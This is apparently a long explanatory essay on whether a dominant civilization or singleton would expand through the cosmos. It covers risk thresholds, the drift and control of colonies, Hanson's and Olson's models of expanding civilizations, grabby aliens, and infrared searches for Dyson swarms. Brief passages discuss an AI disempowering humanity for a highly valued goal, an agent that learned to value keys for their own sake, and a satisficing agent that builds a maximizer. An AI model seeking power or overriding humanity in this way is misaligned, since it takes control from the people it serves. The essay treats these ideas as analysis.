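A *saturating goal* is one that modest resources almost fully achieve. Having such a goal does not by itself stop an agent from expanding, because an agent that would gain little from another galaxy also loses little by building a probe. Danger can stop it, as it did for the singleton with 20 planets. How much danger that takes depends on how value grows with resources.

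Suppose that a singleton can achieve 0.99 of the possible value with the resources of its home system and 1 with the resources of the cosmos. A disaster caused by expansion would leave it with 0. If *p* is the chance that launching brings such a disaster, launching is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1 > 0.99,

which means that *p* must be below 1 per cent. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, launching has an expected value of 0.999, so the singleton should go. At 2 per cent, the expected value is 0.98, and it should stay.

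Now suppose that value is proportional to resources and the cosmos holds 10¹¹ times as much as the home system. If home is worth 1, the cosmos is worth 100 billion. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of disaster, launching has an expected value of 100 million, compared with 1 for staying home.

The answer depends heavily on how value grows with resources. In the table, home's share is the value of home resources divided by the value of everything within reach.

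| How value grows with resources | Home's share of the possible value | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 part in 100 billion | 99.999999999% |
| With the square root | About 3 parts in a million | 99.9997% |
| By an equal amount for each tenfold increase | About 71% | About 29% |
| Home almost achieves the goal | 99% | 1% |
| Home achieves nearly all of it | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

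The third row measures resources by mass, counts value from one tonne upward, and uses the Sun's mass for the home system. A different starting point would change the figures somewhat. The second and third rows show that diminishing returns alone do not make an agent cautious. Even an agent that values each tenfold increase equally would accept more than a one-in-four chance of disaster. A small risk outweighs the benefit only when the home system comes close to fulfilling the goal.

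This weakens the argument for expansion based on how few resources it takes. As an agent gets closer to fully satisfying its goal, another galaxy and the material for a probe both become less valuable to it. But it could still lose as much in a disaster as any other agent, even though it would gain almost nothing from expanding.

The same reasoning could make an agent expand a little and then stop. Suppose that each expansion removes nine-tenths of the remaining gap, so the first takes the agent from 0.99 to 0.999 and the second takes it to 0.9999. The first expansion is worth a risk of up to about 0.9 per cent, the second 0.09 per cent and the third 0.009 per cent. If every expansion carries a risk of 0.05 per cent, the agent expands twice and then stops.

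Staying at home can also be dangerous, which is why Ivliev wanted backups. If a singleton has a 5 per cent chance of destruction at home and settlements elsewhere would eliminate that danger, launching is worthwhile as long as its own risk is below about 6 per cent.

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He expects most of them to be tempted by it, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. But a singleton that controls its home system may already have all the power it needs for a saturating goal.

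### A small wish for more

A civilization is likely to want many things, and for some of them more resources may always be better. Suppose that almost everything it values is available at home and is worth 1 in total, and that it also values each home system's worth of resources at one billionth. This extra value hardly matters at home, but the cosmos holds 100 billion times as many resources, which would add 100. The total would rise from about 1 to about 101, so the civilization would accept a 99 per cent risk of losing everything for a chance to gain those resources.

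Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a similar problem in AI. An AI might value some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. In the example, the extra goal has only a tiny weight, but it comes to dominate the others because the resources are so vast. This effect is the best reason to think that many civilizations with mostly modest goals could still become ambitious.

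However, the result depends on how the civilization combines its goals. It might limit each goal's influence, much as a parliament limits the influence of a party with one seat. If the wish for more resources could count for at most a billionth of the total, even gaining the whole cosmos would add no more than that, and the civilization would stay at home if launching carried a one-in-a-million risk. A government that divides influence among its citizens may behave more like this than a machine that adds up every value without a limit.

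An agent could also accept any plan that met a fixed standard instead of looking for the best one, an approach the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 and called "satisficing". A singleton that required 99% of the possible value could meet this standard at home, but satisficing does not rule out doing more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such an agent could meet its standard by building another powerful agent that maximized something. A reliable limit would have to exclude plans that use too much as well as plans that achieve too little.

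### Which goals do dominant agents get?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for goals that conflict with expansion, such as leaving other worlds untouched or using as few resources as possible. Some of his critics add that developers could plausibly build such goals into an AI.

In reply, Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. These preferences may balance out, in which case the usefulness of power would still make agents more likely to seek it overall. This reply depends on our ignorance, and it would fail if, for example, singletons usually arose from treaties that forbid expansion.

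Thorstad makes the same kind of objection to counting shuffled rewards. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these numbers among the four actions, 18 would make a crime the best choice. This doesn't mean he was lucky to become someone who would help her, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn moral values made some sets of values far more likely than others. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

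Thorstad also distinguishes an agent that pursues something useful from one that pursues it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they expected to escape punishment, because they care about other things too. He is writing about whether AI would disempower humanity, which would require an agent to accept great harm to others. A singleton could settle empty stars without harming anyone, so concern for others might restrain it less, but it would still need a reason to want all of them.

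Training can lead an AI agent to value something useful for its own sake. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from wider experience. When he asked the language model GPT-4o about hoarding keys, it rejected the idea as inefficient. Both findings are weak evidence, because a mature agent with a galaxy's resources may not behave like a simple agent in a game, and a model may not act the way its answers in a conversation suggest.

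Gallow concludes that we need more empirical work on the desires that future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. The same is true of dominant agents in general. An agent built to produce as much of something as possible might have a use for every star, while one built to keep a fixed population healthy and safe might find almost everything it needed at home. To know how many dominant agents would seek unlimited resources, we would have to know how often each kind comes to power, whether it has any desire that more resources would always help it satisfy further, and how dangerous it expects expansion to be.

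## Would a single agent let colonies out of its control?

Some of the danger of expansion comes from the agent's own colonies. A colony 1,000 light years away cannot wait for instructions, because the answer to a question would take 2,000 years to arrive. It has to run its own industry, defend itself and make decisions that nobody foresaw. If its values start to change, a correction from home will also take 2,000 years. If the colony's industry doubles every century, it will have grown about a millionfold by then, and the colony may not want to be corrected.

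A singleton that founds such a colony may therefore end its own dominance. Bostrom counted a singleton's doubts about its own stability among its reasons to hold back.

Estimates of how far a government can reach vary widely. One comes from Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and put the limit at about three months for a one-way message and six months for moving an army. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) cites this estimate in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* and concludes that a government could reach about six light months from its centre, although the limit on messages would seem to allow only three. Both distances extend beyond all the planets of the Solar System but fall far short of the nearest star, 4.2 light years away.

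Ćirković allows for longer delays in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He compares delays of years or decades to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people live much longer, and expects serious trouble only when delays reach thousands of years. If an official with a 40-year career can put up with a six-month wait for a reply, one with a 100,000-year career could, in proportion, put up with 1,250 years, which would be enough to govern a colony 625 light years away. But a coup at the colony might still take only a week, however long officials at home are willing to wait.

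### Hanson's case for a ban

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a strong central government may prefer no distant colonies to free ones. The post is partly an appeal for stories about the resulting struggle. Hanson also speculates that aliens behind UFO reports have banned themselves from founding such colonies, but he expects the same conflict in our future even if no such aliens exist.

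He begins with the long growth of human organizations, from foraging bands to countries that enforce many global norms through their own laws. He thinks much stronger global government is likely in the coming centuries. People would want it to restrain economic competition, limit population and keep their descendants' values from drifting. Artificial life would make these problems more urgent by speeding up natural selection.

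Independent colonies could undo all of this. Their populations could explode, their values could drift, and their industries could outcompete those at home. Colonies would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. The government would therefore want to ban colonies or control them tightly.

Distance makes tight control very hard. Colonists can't wait for approval from home, and if they take part in government as equals, every decision takes far longer. A reader of the post asks why a governor and garrison sent to the colony would obey orders from so far away when replacements would take generations to arrive.

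Hanson adds that one lasting failure can cancel out every success, much as a single launch is enough in Olson's argument, and that the risk grows with the number of colonies. If each colony has a one-in-a-million chance per century of breaking away for good, ten colonies have a 90 per cent chance of all staying loyal for a million years. With 1,000 colonies, we should expect about ten to break away in that time. Hanson concludes that the government may be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond "some manageable limits". He admits that a ban would put the civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, but such a meeting might be a billion years away, too remote to matter much compared with immediate concerns.

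Economic competition is the least convincing of these threats, because goods that take decades to arrive from another star can hardly undercut local ones. A government that cares only about order in its own system could also ignore an escaped colony, unless it feared the colonists' descendants would come back.

Hanson does not discuss such a return in that post, but he considers wars between and within expanding civilizations in "An Alien War Nightmare" (2022), reproduced in the collection *Our Future*. He suggests that parts of one civilization may distrust one another as much as they distrust strangers. The side with more military resources near the fighting would tend to win, and moving large amounts of material faster than about 2 per cent of light speed might take enormous resources. If so, a rich home system would be hard to overrun. But if fast transport took few resources and defence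 were only slightly easier than attack, the stronger side might eventually take all of its neighbour's territory. A singleton deciding whether to send out colonies would have to judge which of these situations its descendants would face.

### Would the colonies fight one another?

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonizing space would create severe threats to humanity. According to Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), the argument is mainly about the Solar System. Deudney thinks that geography would prevent a single government from ruling the settlements there, and that their people would come to differ in body and values. They could fight by steering asteroids at one another, and Earth would be an easy target because of its strong gravity. Fear of attack could also help a totalitarian government take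 over Earth. He therefore wants humanity to stay on Earth for at least the next few centuries.

Communication delays alone can't support this argument, since a radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars. Deudney relies more on the weapons and the differences between peoples, which could threaten a world government long before it sent anything to another star.

Phil Torres extended the argument to the whole cosmos in a 2018 paper in *Futures*, and summarized it in Nautilus. The paper drew on Deudney's work before the book came out. Torres argued that natural selection and technological changes to bodies and brains would turn colonists into many species, with different cultures and perhaps different emotions, which would struggle to understand or trust one another. Each might arm itself for defence, and its neighbours might think it was preparing to attack. This "security dilemma"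 can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

On Earth, governments help prevent such spirals by punishing violence. Torres argues that no government could do this across space, because it would hear of a conflict too late. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, which is close by cosmic standards, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because with so many species, a victim might not know whom to punish, and very powerful weapons could make it tempting to strike first.

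In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher thinks the argument shows at most that we could not rule out a catastrophic war, which is much weaker than showing that one is likely. He also expects isolation to reduce conflict, because colonies 200 light years apart that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over.

Ćirković wrote his 2019 paper in reply to Torres, whose account he calls "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He expects advanced minds to lose aggression, along with other biological drives. This does not fully answer Torres, because a security dilemma can arise from mistrust alone. Ćirković accepts that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but says Torres has to show that these differences would lead to war.

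His points about warfare are stronger. Defenders would have an enormous advantage in supplies and local knowledge. Like Sandberg, he thinks they could also destroy most of what an invader came for. Even if colonists had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain free. He also doubts that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres imagines, since scattering the Milky Way's stars would take the energy in more than 3,000 Suns.

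If Ćirković is right about defence, a singleton has less to fear from a rebellious colony, but it also has little chance of retaking it. Whether the singleton should expand then depends on how much it minds losing control of its colonies.

Ćirković also objects that preventing people from becoming different would require repression, on Earth as well as in space. Fenwick similarly argues that Deudney's book says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone at home. A singleton that already had the power to coerce people might be less troubled by this need than a democracy would.

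### Copying the goals exactly

A singleton could try to prevent drift by sending out probes with exactly its own goals. But if each new probe copied its instructions from a single older one, some copies would contain errors. If each new probe has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving altered goals, and passes any alteration on, about five million of the 250 billion probes produced by 38 doublings will have goals that the singleton did not choose.

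Error correction can almost eliminate this problem. Suppose each probe carries several copies of its instructions and follows the majority when it builds another probe. Each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage. In the table, a failure is any case in which most copies are damaged.

| Copies in each probe | Chance that a new probe gets altered goals | Failures expected while building 250 billion probes |
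|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 250,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 330 billion | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million billion | 0.0000025 |

Like storing copies of an institution's founding values, this method does not correct a mistake that every copy shares. It also requires goals that a machine can store and copy, so a singleton made up of human citizens could not use it on its colonists.

Even perfect copies may come to behave differently. A colony told to create happy lives has to decide which new kinds of mind count as happy, and two colonies with different experiences may decide differently even if their instructions remain identical. The singleton could forbid its machines to learn, but a colony that has to act alone for 2,000 years needs to learn in order to handle surprises. Getting better at handling them also makes its behavior harder to predict.

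Ćirković mentions another possibility from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds running on computers send copies of themselves on long journeys and later merge with any copies that are willing. A copy that had changed a great deal might refuse.

### Colonies that need no supervision

A colony that shares the singleton's goals doesn't need orders from it. Sharing goals works best when the goals don't depend on who carries them out. For example, an agent that wants as many happy lives as possible has no reason to care whether it or a copy creates them.

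If a singleton wants to stay in power, an exact copy of it will want power for itself and so will be a rival. The singleton would have to give its colonies a different goal, such as keeping the home government in power, and it could not be sure that this goal would be as stable as its own.

Colonies also need evidence that their neighbours still share their goals, because Torres's spiral of mistrust can begin when a colony suspects that its neighbour has changed. Colonies ten light years apart could inspect one another with a round-trip delay of only 20 years, however far they were from home. A loyal majority could then isolate any colony that had drifted, much as the undamaged copies outvote a damaged one. But if a whole region drifted together, its inspectors might see nothing wrong.

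### Machines without a society

The singleton could send out simple machines instead of founding societies. The machines could gather energy and material without being able to change their goals or govern themselves. Each could carry a counter that stops its descendants from copying themselves after 40 generations, enough for the 38 doublings needed to reach every star in the galaxy.

The probes would have to be simple enough to trust but capable enough to work on planets that nobody had seen up close. They might also be easy for a more intelligent rival to take over. If a counter limited their copying, selection would favour probes with a broken counter, because they would keep multiplying after the others stopped. Giving each probe several independent counters would make this failure much less likely.

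Such machines suit a singleton that wants to store resources for later or deny them to others. They are less useful to one that wants to fill distant systems with happy people, because those people would form societies and might choose their own aims.

### Sending the resources home

The singleton could instead have the gathered resources sent back to its home system, where it can watch over their use. Hanson points out in "An Alien War Nightmare" that this is much harder than sending out probes, because a tiny probe can grow into an industry using material it finds on arrival, while a large cargo has to travel the whole way. He thinks fast transport might still be efficient if the destination could recover the energy of the arriving cargo.

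Slow shipments of hydrogen seem practical for a patient agent. With perfectly efficient machinery, accelerating hydrogen to 2 per cent of light speed takes about 3 per cent of the energy it would release by fusion. Stopping it takes about the same amount again if no energy is recovered. Accelerating it to half of light speed would take more than 20 times the energy it could supply. The slower cargo would take 50,000 years to travel 1,000 light years.

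Distant galaxies are a harder case because the expansion of the universe limits the combined distance of the trip out and back. Even at nearly the speed of light, a round trip is possible only to galaxies within half the maximum one-way distance. These are about an eighth of the galaxies a one-way probe could reach, and slow cargo could return from far fewer.

The shipments could also be dangerous. At 2 per cent of light speed, each kilogram has as much energy as 4,000 tonnes of TNT, so a colony that can deliver cargo to the home system can also bombard it. Deudney has a similar worry about asteroids, since the technology for deflecting them from Earth could also steer them towards it.

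Colonies could send information instead, such as the results of long calculations. Sending it takes very little energy, and the home civilization can check some results, such as mathematical proofs, more easily than it could find them. But Ćirković expects harmful ideas to spread between stars more easily by signals and self-reproducing software than by war. A singleton that feared its colonies' values would have to be careful about what it read.

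### If the colonies drift apart

The argument that a dominant agent will seek ever more resources depends on whether it can trust agents it cannot supervise. A singleton that is confident in its copies can expand for the reasons Bostrom gives, but one that doubts them might not expand, even if it holds all the power in its home system.

How much a singleton would need to trust its colonies depends on its goals. One that wanted as many happy lives as possible might accept that a tenth of its colonies would abandon that goal, as long as they did not attack the others or create great suffering. One that existed to prevent competition might regard even a single independent colony as a failure. The government Hanson describes is of this second kind, because people support it for the regulation that free colonies would undermine.

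Such a government could still expand as far as it could supervise. If it accepted a 50-year wait for replies, it could settle everything within 25 light years. That would be about 150 star systems, based on Ivliev's figure of roughly 10,000 within 100 light years. It would be far richer than we are, but it would not be seeking all the resources it could get.

If the singleton expands further and its colonies diverge, the competition it had suppressed can begin again. Hanson based his 1998 argument about selection on the light-speed limit to travel, which also keeps a singleton from correcting its colonies. Once their values differ and nobody can stop them from acting accordingly, two of his four assumptions hold. Ćirković thinks advanced minds will leave natural selection behind, but his reply to Torres lends some support to the idea of renewed competition. He argues that an agent devoted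 to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would be much more likely to fill the universe with its values.

The race also requires unclaimed stars. If a colony surrounded by settled territory drifts, it can take little from its neighbours when defence is strong. A colony at the frontier has open space ahead of it, and it is also among the farthest from home, with many rounds of copying behind it.

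Even if only one probe in 50,000 had altered goals, frontier selection could put the descendants of a few such probes in the lead if the probes spread from star to star and so went through enough generations. Colonists in the newest territory could then have the singleton's technology without sharing the goals for which it sent out the first probe.

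## Is one expanding civilization enough, and what does the sky show?

Whether colonies keep their founders' goals matters less if the claim is only that ambitious civilizations end up with most resources. Olson's 2015 paper allowed that most advanced civilizations might turn inward. Its argument needed only a few to expand, since nobody else would compete with them for the rest of the universe.

Expanding civilizations could hold most of the settled stars even if very few civilizations expand. Hanson and his co-authors estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that each expanding civilization will eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies. They estimate that the average galaxy, which is much smaller than ours, has about 100 million stars, so each expander would have at least ten trillion. If every other civilization keeps to one star, expanders will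 hold most of the settled stars as long as at least one civilization in ten trillion expands.

The argument works whatever makes the few expand, whether competition, a dominant agent or an accident. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, imagines that most alien species are "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", but one of them might still carelessly build a superintelligent machine that gathers resources without limit. One such exception would be enough, just as a single launch from a divided civilization would be.

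Speed also matters, because the volume a civilization fills grows with the cube of its speed. If one type of civilization expands at 90 per cent of light speed and another at 30 per cent, each faster civilization fills 27 times as much space in the same time. The faster type could be ten times rarer and still fill more of the universe, as long as both had room to expand.

An early start matters even more. In his 2017 paper, Olson considers a young civilization that begins to expand just as it sees the first signs of another one expanding. He assumes that neither will share or fight over a galaxy, so whoever arrives first keeps it. If they start three billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, the latecomer gets, by his formula, about 35 per cent of what it would have had alone. At 90 per cent of light speed, it gets only about 6 per cent, because the other civilization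 is already close behind the light that revealed it.

This argument assumes that some civilizations become ambitious and concludes that these will end up with most of the resources. It doesn't support the claim that most civilizations become ambitious. It also requires at least one expander to arise. If the expected number of expanders in the reachable universe is 0.001, its resources will probably stay unclaimed. Olson also assumes that expanders will try to control as much matter as they can, which Hanson's fastest colonists would not do.

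Olson accepted that aggressive expansion must be rare, since otherwise another civilization would probably have filled our galaxy before humans evolved. The highest rate he modelled was about one new expanding civilization per supercluster of galaxies per billion years. He pointed out that the rate could be this low because technological life hardly ever arises, or because it arises often but almost never expands.

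### Would anyone stop at the edge of a galaxy?

Most searches for very large civilizations have looked for single galaxies that a civilization has filled. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, argues that such galaxies should rarely occur alone. His "expansion hypothesis" is that a civilization that fills its home galaxy will probably go on to others. By "probably" he means that the chance isn't tiny. His conclusions hold if it is about one in ten, but would need revising if it were one in a thousand.

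He reasons that a civilization spread over a whole galaxy has already mastered travel between stars, and that travel between galaxies mainly takes longer. It has also rejected every argument for staying at home, and it evidently wants distant resources. If it has self-replicating probes, a mild wish to continue among the inhabitants of any one of its hundred billion star systems would be enough to spread it to other galaxies.

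This is convincing about motives. A government that wanted to keep control of its colonies would have stopped long before it filled a galaxy 100,000 light years across. The hypothesis is weaker on engineering, because the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson assumed that no colonizing ship could reliably and rapidly cross even a million light years in one flight. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that probes could be confined to our local group of galaxies if there were ten times as much dangerous dust as they expected. A civilization might therefore stop expanding because its ships could not travel any farther.

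In his 2018 paper, Olson used the hypothesis to estimate how many civilizations could have filled one galaxy and stopped. If such civilizations arise at no more than the highest plausible rate for expanders, and expanders travel at more than half the speed of light, fewer than ten of them are visible in the whole sky. But the hypothesis starts from a civilization that has already filled a galaxy, so we can't use it to estimate how many civilizations ever spread beyond where they began.

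### Why fast expanders are hard to see coming

In Olson's 2018 model, expanding civilizations appear at random places and times, and each fills a sphere that grows in all directions at the same speed *v*, measured as a share of the speed of light. He expects them to have similar speeds because they would all face the same physical limits.

The fraction of the universe they have filled by now is *h*, where

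1 − h = exp(−αv³s).

Here *α* is the peak rate at which expanding civilizations appear in a given volume, and *s* combines the size and age of the region whose light could have reached us. The expected number of civilizations that we could see is

α(1 − v³)s.

The factor 1 − *v*³ leaves out every civilization that started near enough and early enough to have reached us already, since our galaxy looks untouched. Combining the two formulas removes *α* and *s*. The chance of seeing at least one expanding civilization is then

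1 − (1 − h)^(v^(−3) − 1).

If expanders have filled a tenth of the universe and travel at half the speed of light, the exponent is 7. The chance of seeing nobody is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so the chance of seeing somebody is about 52 per cent. At 90 per cent of light speed, the exponent is 0.37, and the chance of seeing somebody falls to about 4 per cent.

| Share of the universe already filled | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.99 |
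|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 52% | 10% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 48% | 23% | 2% |

Fast expanders are hard to see because their ships arrive soon after their light, and we could see them coming only between the two arrivals. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its first light reaches us after a billion years. Ships travelling at half the speed of light arrive a billion years later, so we could watch them coming for a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, this period is only about 110 million years, and at 99 per cent it is about 10 million.

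Nobody knows *α*, but Olson sets an upper limit on it. If expanders appeared much more often than this limit allows, they would by now have taken most of the galaxies in which a civilization like ours could arise, and we would have arisen implausibly late. At the limit, expanders would have filled about 63 per cent of the universe, and humanity would be among the last 7 to 10 per cent of civilizations to arise in an untouched galaxy.

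Even then, the expected number in view is only *v*⁻³ − 1, which is seven at half the speed of light and about 0.4 at 90 per cent. A rate ten times lower would cut these numbers to a tenth. Since *α* is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, Olson thinks we should expect to see no modified galaxies, however carefully we look. He calls this an "extragalactic Fermi paradox", which could arise even if ambitious civilizations had already filled a substantial part of the universe.

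### An inference from our early date

Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson argue that we have indirect evidence of expanding civilizations, because humanity seems to have appeared too early. They start with a standard model in which life must pass several "hard steps" to produce a civilization. Each step would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so the chance of completing *n* of them within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. The same mathematics describes cancer, in which one cell must accumulate several rare mutations.

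If a civilization takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce one. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If the planets of these longer-lived stars are habitable, nearly all civilizations should appear in the very distant future, around stars much smaller than ours.

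They explain why we appeared so early by proposing a deadline. If the visibly expanding civilizations they call "grabby" will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises in an untouched galaxy must do so before then.

They estimate the number of hard steps, which sets the power in their model, from the history of life on Earth, and take six as a middle value. They estimate how often grabby civilizations arise by assuming that our own date is a typical one for such a civilization to begin, and how fast they expand from our not seeing any. They conclude that grabby civilizations control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today, expand at more than half the speed of light, and would meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

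Olson's formula shows why the expansion speed has to be high. If grabby civilizations had filled 45 per cent of the universe by expanding at half the speed of light, we would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing one, compared with 20 per cent if they had expanded at 90 per cent of light speed.

The argument is weaker if complex life cannot survive around small stars, because humanity's early date is then less surprising. Hanson and his co-authors reply that small stars would have to be almost entirely unsuitable to remove the surprise. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, and there are six hard steps, humanity would still be among the earliest 11 per cent or so of civilizations. But an event with a one-in-nine chance hardly needs a special explanation, so the case for a deadline depends heavily on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth.

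Assuming that we appeared at a typical time is also controversial. Olson notes that Ćirković and Amedeo Balbi have criticized his earlier work for relying on our "typicality in time". The only civilization we know of is our own, and we would observe it whether or not its date is typical.

Hanson and his co-authors also use the empty sky to set the model's speed of expansion, so the empty sky can count against the model only if the required speed is impossible. They consider whether grabby civilizations might instead change their regions too subtly for us to have noticed. The speed could then be much lower, and astronomers might find faint circular borders across the sky. Ivliev makes a similar point that if machines expand too quietly for us to see, we can infer little about whether they exist from not having seen them.

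Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that most civilizations become grabby, because the model leaves open how many quiet civilizations arise for each grabby one. With a middle estimate of the hard steps, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization ever to have arisen in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active there now, even if quiet civilizations last a million years. Finding the remains of a single quiet civilization nearby would therefore suggest that expansion is extremely uncommon.

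### Counting our existence as evidence

In 2020 Olson tried to estimate the rate of expansion without assuming that we live at a typical time. He used the *self-indication assumption*, which favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in exactly our situation that it predicts.

The assumption affects the estimate in two ways. A universe that produces more expanding civilizations presumably produces more civilizations like ours too, since every expander was once at our stage. But if expanders are too common, they leave few untouched galaxies for anyone like us to appear in. Olson started by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of *α*. After he applied the assumption, every value of *h* from 0 to 1 became equally likely. Averaging his earlier formula over these values gives the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible:

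1 − v³.

This is about 88 per cent at half the speed of light (0.5c), 49 per cent at 0.8c and 27 per cent at 0.9c. It is much more optimistic than his 2018 result because it makes very low rates unlikely.

By the same method, if astronomers surveyed the whole sky and found nobody, the expected rate of expansion would fall to *v*³ times its earlier value, where *v* is the expanders' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The rate would fall to one-eighth for expanders at half the speed of light, and to 73 per cent for those at 90 per cent. Even after the failed search, Olson's formula implies that expanders travelling at half the speed of light will eventually fill about 95 per cent of the universe.

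Such confidence after finding nothing looks suspicious, and Olson himself calls the self-indication assumption the weakest part of his argument. He compares it to a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher" who keeps betting that life is plentiful even as more and more experiments suggest otherwise.

### Searches for captured starlight

Astronomers can look for the heat that a civilization produces when it uses energy on a large scale. A civilization that captures starlight must eventually give off nearly all of that energy, mostly as infrared radiation. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would therefore be dimmer than normal in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Dust has the same effect, so the main difficulty is telling the two apart.

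In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and similar objects observed by WISE, an infrared space telescope. They searched by colour, and because ordinary dusty galaxies can look similar, they could detect only civilizations that capture at least half of a galaxy's light. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for the extreme case, a galaxy completely enclosed by a screen barely warmer than empty space.

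Two 2026 searches were much more sensitive. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) treated each galaxy's infrared light as an upper limit on the heat a civilization there could be producing. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) instead used measurements in 24 wavelength bands to work out how much light comes from each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole, then checked whether any heat was left unexplained.

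| Search | Galaxies examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | About 100,000 | No civilization capturing more than about 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight |
| Lacki, 2016 | About 3 million | No galaxy completely enclosed at a very low temperature |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | At most 0.016% of galaxies turn 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at about 27°C |
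| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | Fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture 25% of their starlight |

The percentages in the last two rows follow from a rule. If a survey would have detected every case among *N* galaxies and finds none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below about 3/*N*. For 19,617 galaxies, this limit is 0.015 per cent.

Curtis and colleagues criticize the larger search because it can only set upper limits, can't identify a candidate, and compares every galaxy with the Milky Way's brightness instead of the galaxy's own. It also removed galaxies with the infrared colours of an active black hole or a burst of star formation, although a civilization could produce the same colours. Huang and colleagues found that leaving those galaxies in hardly changed their overall upper limit.

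To test their method, Curtis and colleagues added artificial swarm signals of varying strength to real data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that captured only 4 to 5 per cent of the light. The spectra of all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm.

Civilizations could also release their energy as radio waves. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes from existing radio surveys that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits a galaxy's worth of power this way.

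The best-known candidates are single stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes Project Hephaistos's search of about five million stars within 1,000 light years. In 2024 the project announced seven small red stars with more infrared light than expected. But WISE images are so blurred that a dusty galaxy behind a star can look like part of it, and such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven by chance.

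Astronomers had already found radio emission at three of the candidates. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source* (2025) examines one of these and explains how a background galaxy could make an ordinary star look like an excellent candidate. After further observations, including James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates, *Project Hephaistos* (2026) concludes that background galaxies are the leading explanation for all seven and for three later candidates.

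These searches are good evidence against civilizations that fill one galaxy, use much of its light and then stop, but much weaker evidence against civilizations that spread quickly between galaxies. A typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample is about 280 million light years away. Ships travelling from there at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive only about 31 million years after the first light from their expansion, and we would have to be looking during that short period to see the expansion before they arrived.

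The 3/*N* rule also treats each galaxy as a separate test, but expanders would occupy whole groups of neighbouring galaxies. A survey of 20,000 galaxies in a few hundred groups is therefore closer to a few hundred tests. Olson modelled 81 scenarios in his 2015 estimates. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light years away, and often much farther, to expect to see one galaxy-spanning civilization.

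### Holding resources without using them

A civilization might also have reason to gather resources now and use them later. In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations are dormant. They called this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the summer sleep of some animals in hot weather.

The idea relies on a limit to how efficiently a computer can work. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

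E = kT ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The universe is cooling as it expands, so the same store of energy could pay for far more computation in the distant future. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković put the possible gain at a factor of about 10³⁰. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would then have a reason to claim a region, guard it and wait.

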